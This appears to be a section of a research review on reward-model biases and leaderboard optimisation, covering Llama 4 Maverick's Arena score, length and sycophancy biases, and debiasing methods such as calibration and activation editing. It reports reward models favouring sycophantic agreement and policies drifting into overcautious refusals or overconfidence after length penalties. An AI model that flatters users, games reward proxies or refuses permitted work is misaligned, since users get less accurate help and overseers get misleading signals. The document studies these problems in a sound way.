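Developers can also optimise a model for a leaderboard. The clearest case is an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which the Arena's operators called "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Meta advertised this version's Arena score of 1417 in its Llama 4 announcement, which Willison also quotes. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version Meta released to the public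 lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

The leaderboard's operators published more than 2,000 contests involving an unreleased version of Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. It also reports that the model fell from second place to fifth with style control switched on. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the released version ranked much lower, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

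The measured style features explain only part of the experimental version's success. Style control may miss much of what voters liked, such as the experimental version's tone, or the two versions may have differed in ability as well as style. Emoji were probably not the main reason voters preferred it, judging by Arena's regression with tone. Meta's exact training method isn't public, so although the model was tuned to human preference, the reward is unknown.

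*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to optimise for votes. Some companies could test many private versions of a model in the Arena and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model. Selecting this way rewards luck as well as appeal, since even two identical copies of one model, entered by the researchers, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

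It is unclear how much entering many versions helps. One passage of the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points for 20. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, and they disclose this.

In a more informative experiment, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena contests. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena prompts.

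| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. The gain could also be legitimate, since a model that has seen the kinds of questions Arena users ask should answer them better, and the knowledge test wouldn't measure that improvement.

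This experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how training on the votes themselves would affect a model. The researchers also didn't measure style. If the model trained on 70% Arena data wrote longer or warmer answers, some of its gain could come from the AI judge favoring such answers. Comparing the length, formatting and tone of the three models' answers would be an easy way to check.

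## Can the sensitivity be removed without shifting it to another feature?

A developer who finds that a reward model favours long or list-heavy answers can change the training pairs, correct the scores afterwards or edit the model's internal activations. Each approach can weaken the response to a named feature, often with little effort. But a policy trained on the corrected reward may then rely on some other feature, and very few studies have measured enough to rule this out.

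### Changing the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs from the models' original training data in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, leaving the chosen one unchanged. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these new pairs, mixed with examples from Chatbot Arena so that the data would still resemble ordinary conversations.

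| Feature | Change in miscalibration rate |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |
| Average | −6.9 points (39.4% to 32.5%) |

Almost all of the improvement is on vagueness and jargon. With about 100 pairs per feature, the gain on length is three or four pairs per model, which could be chance. The losses on sycophancy and structure are about as small. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

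Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the losses to overcorrection. The original models already favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, and retraining lowered both preferences further. This happened because the added feature appears only in the rejected response of each training pair, so the model learns to penalize a feature such as lists rather than ignore it. Adding lists to the chosen response equally often would have been more neutral.

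Nobody judged the new pairs either. The original labeller preferred the chosen response to a plain version of the rejected one, and might have changed their mind if the rejected one had been formatted as a tidy list, though probably not if it had contained jargon.

The retraining also brought the models closer to matching how often people accept a feature, but did not make them much better at recognising the answers in which people accept it. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, while the miscalibration rate fell by less than a fifth.

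Other changes to the data have had side effects. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation between length and score but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reweighting in *Patterning in Practice* helped with the hard cases in RM-Bench but lowered accuracy by 44 points on the easy comparisons for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. It had given less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the new model leaned towards refusals.

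### Correcting the score

The simplest correction to a score is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every character. At 0.001 points per character, 500 extra characters lower the score by half a point. A fixed penalty assumes that the relationship between length and score is linear, with the same slope for every reward model.

Post-hoc reward calibration, a method from Huang and colleagues, instead estimates the link between length and score from a large batch of scored responses. For each response, it fits a line to the scores of others of similar length, weighting the closest ones most, and subtracts the score that the line predicts. The remainder is how much better the response scored than others of about the same length. Neither method needs retraining, but the calibration assumes that longer answers are no better on average.

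In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested both corrections on RM-Bench, where style favours the correct response in easy comparisons and the incorrect one in hard comparisons.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
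| | Length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| | Calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| | Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| | Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Calibration nearly closed the gap between easy and hard comparisons for GRM. For FsfairX, it reversed the bias, and the model did 20 points better when the correct response was the plainer one. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so someone looking only at that number would think the correction had no effect.

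### Editing the activations

When a reward model processes a response, each neuron in each layer produces a number called an activation. Shinoda and colleagues' own method, CIRM, targets neurons whose activations track a surface feature. To find them, they recorded every neuron's activation at the end of each response in 500 RewardBench examples and correlated the activations with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores a new response, CIRM replaces the activations of the most strongly correlated neurons with their median values from the 500 examples, so those neurons give the same output whether the response is long or short.

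An automatic search with 100 trials determined how many neurons to replace for each feature. The result was about 21,000 of GRM's 1.2 million neurons, but only about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million.

As Shinoda and colleagues stress, CIRM avoids the trade-off between easy and hard comparisons, but mainly because it changes so little. GRM's accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. In RewardBench pairs where the better response had fewer exclamation marks, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2%. These percentages fit a set of 97 pairs, so the gain is a single pair.

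The results for trained policies look better. The researchers had GRM choose the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B on those pairs with DPO. Adding CIRM raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 41.9% and its raw win rate from 47.5% to 50.1%. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to choose the pairs gave similar rates, 40.6% and 49.6%. Average answer length hardly changed (2,193 without CIRM and 2,201 with it), so the gain didn't come from shorter answers. With a Gemma model as the policy, CIRM raised the length-controlled rate by 0.4 points and lowered the raw rate by 0.6.

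Fein and colleagues remove a direction in the activations instead of individual neurons. To find the direction for length, they collect the final-layer activations for verbose and concise correct solutions to the same problems, average each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, the difference is a direction p that points from "concise" to "verbose". For a new response with activations h, they calculate

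h′ = h − (p · h) p

The dot product p · h measures how far the response lies in the verbose direction. Subtracting that amount of p from h gives h′, and the reward model then calculates its score from h′. In an invented example, a padded answer measures 2.0 in this direction and a concise one 0.5, and the model's last layer adds 0.3 points per unit. Removing the direction lowers the padded answer's score by 0.6 points and the concise answer's by 0.15, so the padded answer loses 0.45 points relative to the concise one.

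The table shows how often three reward models preferred a correct mathematics solution to an incorrect one, before and after the edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa v2 | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

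The same procedure removed the old model's reward for padding and most of the two newer models' penalty for it. The old model then did slightly worse than guessing on both kinds of solution, because length had been its only useful signal.

The edit requires no retraining, and most of the directions needed only about 500 examples. Removing several directions at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, with the AllenAI model losing 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues describe the average drop as no significant loss, but their statistical test only rules out a drop of more than 5 points.

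### Which biases survive in strong reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the leaderboards, and found several biases in all five. One was a penalty for hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the rate at which it scored higher than an incorrect one by 22.6 points on average. Removing a single direction for hedging brought this penalty to within 4 points of zero for every model. The models also favoured some positions in a list of options over others, and the same method reduced this bias in some models.

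Sycophancy was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly. The models favored the user's suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. On one benchmark, removing the direction for agreement reduced Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions, on questions the model had answered incorrectly on its own, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics questions, the edit raised the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered its agreement with correct ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

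The likely reason is that the direction represents agreement in general. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00 at distinguishing verbose solutions from concise ones, but only 0.49 to 0.77 at distinguishing agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. If the activations barely distinguish harmful from helpful agreement, removing a single direction can't eliminate one and keep the other.

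As a fifth bias, all five models gave slightly higher or lower scores to responses typical of particular language models. Fein and colleagues doubt that a simple edit could fix this.

None of these experiments tried to remove a preference for positive sentiment. CIRM's work on exclamation marks comes closest, but exclamation marks are a poor proxy for tone. It is unknown whether sentiment behaves more like length or more like sycophancy inside a reward model.

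### How removing one feature can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that even if one of these corrections completely removes the reward model's sensitivity to length, training may then push the policy harder towards other features. They call this reward bias substitution.

They start with an idealised correction. Take a fixed set of responses, measure a list of features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and use linear regression to split the reward into a part for each feature and a remainder:

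R = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + ... + remainder

Each g measures how much the reward relies on that feature. To remove length, subtract its part:

R′ = R − g₁φ₁

On the same set of responses, the coefficient for length is now exactly zero and the others are unchanged, so the correction appears to have affected only length.

But how far a feature moves in training also depends on which features occur together in the policy's own answers. As an invented example, take a reward that gives 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 1 point for each standard deviation of confident wording. If both follow a normal distribution and β is 1, the ideal policy's formula gives these average increases in confidence:

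| Correlation of length and confidence in the policy's answers | Rewarding both | After removing the length reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the top row, longer answers tend to contain more hedging, so rewarding length limits the increase in confidence. Removing the length reward doubles that increase, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. In the bottom row, the same correction makes the policy less confident than it would have been without it.

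### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

All three rows of that example use the same reward model and the same correction but differ in the policy. A benchmark that scores a fixed set of responses doesn't test the policy, so it would give identical results for all three.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version. They sort corrections by what happens to the trained policy:

| True reward of the policy's answers | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
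|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then construct four starting policies for which the same correction leads to success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, respectively. Every possible score on the fixed test set is the same in all four cases, even if the set includes the true reward of every response.

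A test set can't guarantee the result for every policy, because it contains no information about which one a developer will train, but it can still be a useful predictor. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n sampling worked, and 0.61 with the results of PPO.

They also found a practical case of the problem when they applied Huang and colleagues' calibration to five reward models. Across all the answers to AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B, the within-prompt correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a weak preference for longer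 answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones. When the AllenAI model picked from 64 candidate answers to school mathematics problems, calibration lowered the accuracy of its picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and colleagues' method did better in the same comparison. It weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five models, and four of them picked better answers on AlpacaEval. With the AllenAI model, though, the new picks had a length-controlled win rate of only 46.2% against the old ones. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so they are reporting a failure of their own method.

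### The length-penalty experiment

To look for substitution in a trained policy, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They set λ to 0 (a control with no penalty), 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds.

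| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge test | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, and scores on the multiple-choice test held steady. But with the stronger penalty, accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points, and the model's stated confidence (the probability it gives that its trivia answer is right) rose slightly. Training without a penalty caused neither change, so the penalty is the likely cause.

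Lamparth and colleagues class this as harmful substitution. They attribute it to reward models giving hedged answers lower scores and a length penalty further encouraging the policy to drop hedging. That fits the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found, but the numbers support it only weakly. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Overcorrection would look much the same, because the penalty would make the model's answers worse without a matching fall in its stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward for confidence caused the change, or whether the penalised models refused more questions.

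The size of the loss is also uncertain. The 95% range for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. Testing each run on 1,000 questions would alone give an error of only about 3 points either way, so the four runs must have differed a lot. The 4-point drop at λ = 4 could be due to chance. The evidence of harm comes from four runs of a 3-billion-parameter model, with one reward model and one set of training prompts.

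There was also little verbosity to correct. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens during training, and without a penalty the average length grew only from 192 to 204. In some other studies, ordinary training has doubled the length of answers. The stronger penalty made answers shorter than they were before training. A developer trying to bring a much wordier model back to its normal length might see less damage, or might need a larger penalty and see more.

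Lamparth and colleagues describe similar evidence from larger models. Another team used the same kind of penalty with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the policies still deteriorated late in training, this time by refusing too cautiously. That team gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a length penalty can cause problems in features other than length, but they don't show how often this happens.

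### Thirty papers and a missing measurement

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to certify success. In five, the policy's answers got worse in at least one setting, though two of these failures appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. In one of the other three, Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO, the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting of β. Another twelve papers reported a better policy but did not check a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy.

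This doesn't mean that the 30 methods failed. Lamparth and colleagues applied a demanding standard of their own, and the better policies in twelve papers still have some value. A developer might also be content with a contaminated success, in which answers improve overall but become a little more confident. But the omission matters for anyone concerned about tone. Length and refusals were the only extra features that any of the papers tracked in a policy's answers, so a shift from length to cheerfulness would have gone unnoticed.

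The proposed remedy is to examine the policy's own answers. A developer would optimise the same starting model separately against the original reward and the corrected one, then compare the two sets of answers on quality and, at a minimum, on length, confidence and sycophancy. Best-of-n sampling is enough, so the model needs no further training. Because the results depend on the starting model, Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with a second model from a different family.

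Sycophancy is on their list because it is linked to length. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement. But in the GRPO experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave up an answer when the user questioned it.

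They also ask developers to report the spread of the scores before and after a correction. The ideal policy depends on exp(r/β), so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, and the policy stays closer to its starting point. This change doesn't show up in ranking accuracy, because halving every score leaves the rankings the same.

If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the feature. If a partial correction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong, but if none does, the feature probably carried useful information. Even all these checks together cover only the features on the list, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge.

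### Removing a feature that people like

The voters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study liked lists. Training the reward models to score lists lower made the models worse at predicting human choices, so it is hard to call that a correction. A developer might still want fewer lists, perhaps because they work badly in a voice assistant, but that is a product decision.

For length, a correction that depends on the prompt makes more sense than a uniform one. Lamparth and colleagues report that in experiments by Bu and colleagues, two standard ways of removing length bias more than doubled the error rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. Bu and colleagues instead split the reward into a quality part and a length part, then added the length part back with a weight learned for each prompt. GPT-4o judged the resulting policy better than one trained on an ordinary reward model in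 37% of comparisons and worse in 28%, with the rest ties. The new policy's answers were also shorter (228 tokens against 261). This was a single training run, so the margin is uncertain, but the approach fits the evidence that people want longer answers to some prompts and not to others.

Whether reducing a reward model's preference for sycophantic answers counts as an improvement can depend on the standard used. Retraining lowered this preference, which made the models worse at matching voters' choices. Fein and colleagues count agreement with a false claim as an error even if many people like it, so the same change could be an improvement by their standard. I expect most developers to prefer accuracy here, but they should then judge the result by accuracy rather than by agreement with voters.

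Tone probably needs the most care. Arena voters and the PRISM annotators wanted different tones, and removing all sensitivity to tone would ignore both groups. In the kettle example, few people would object if the warmer of two complete answers won. The mistake is that warmth lets an incomplete answer win, so a test has to vary completeness as well as tone.
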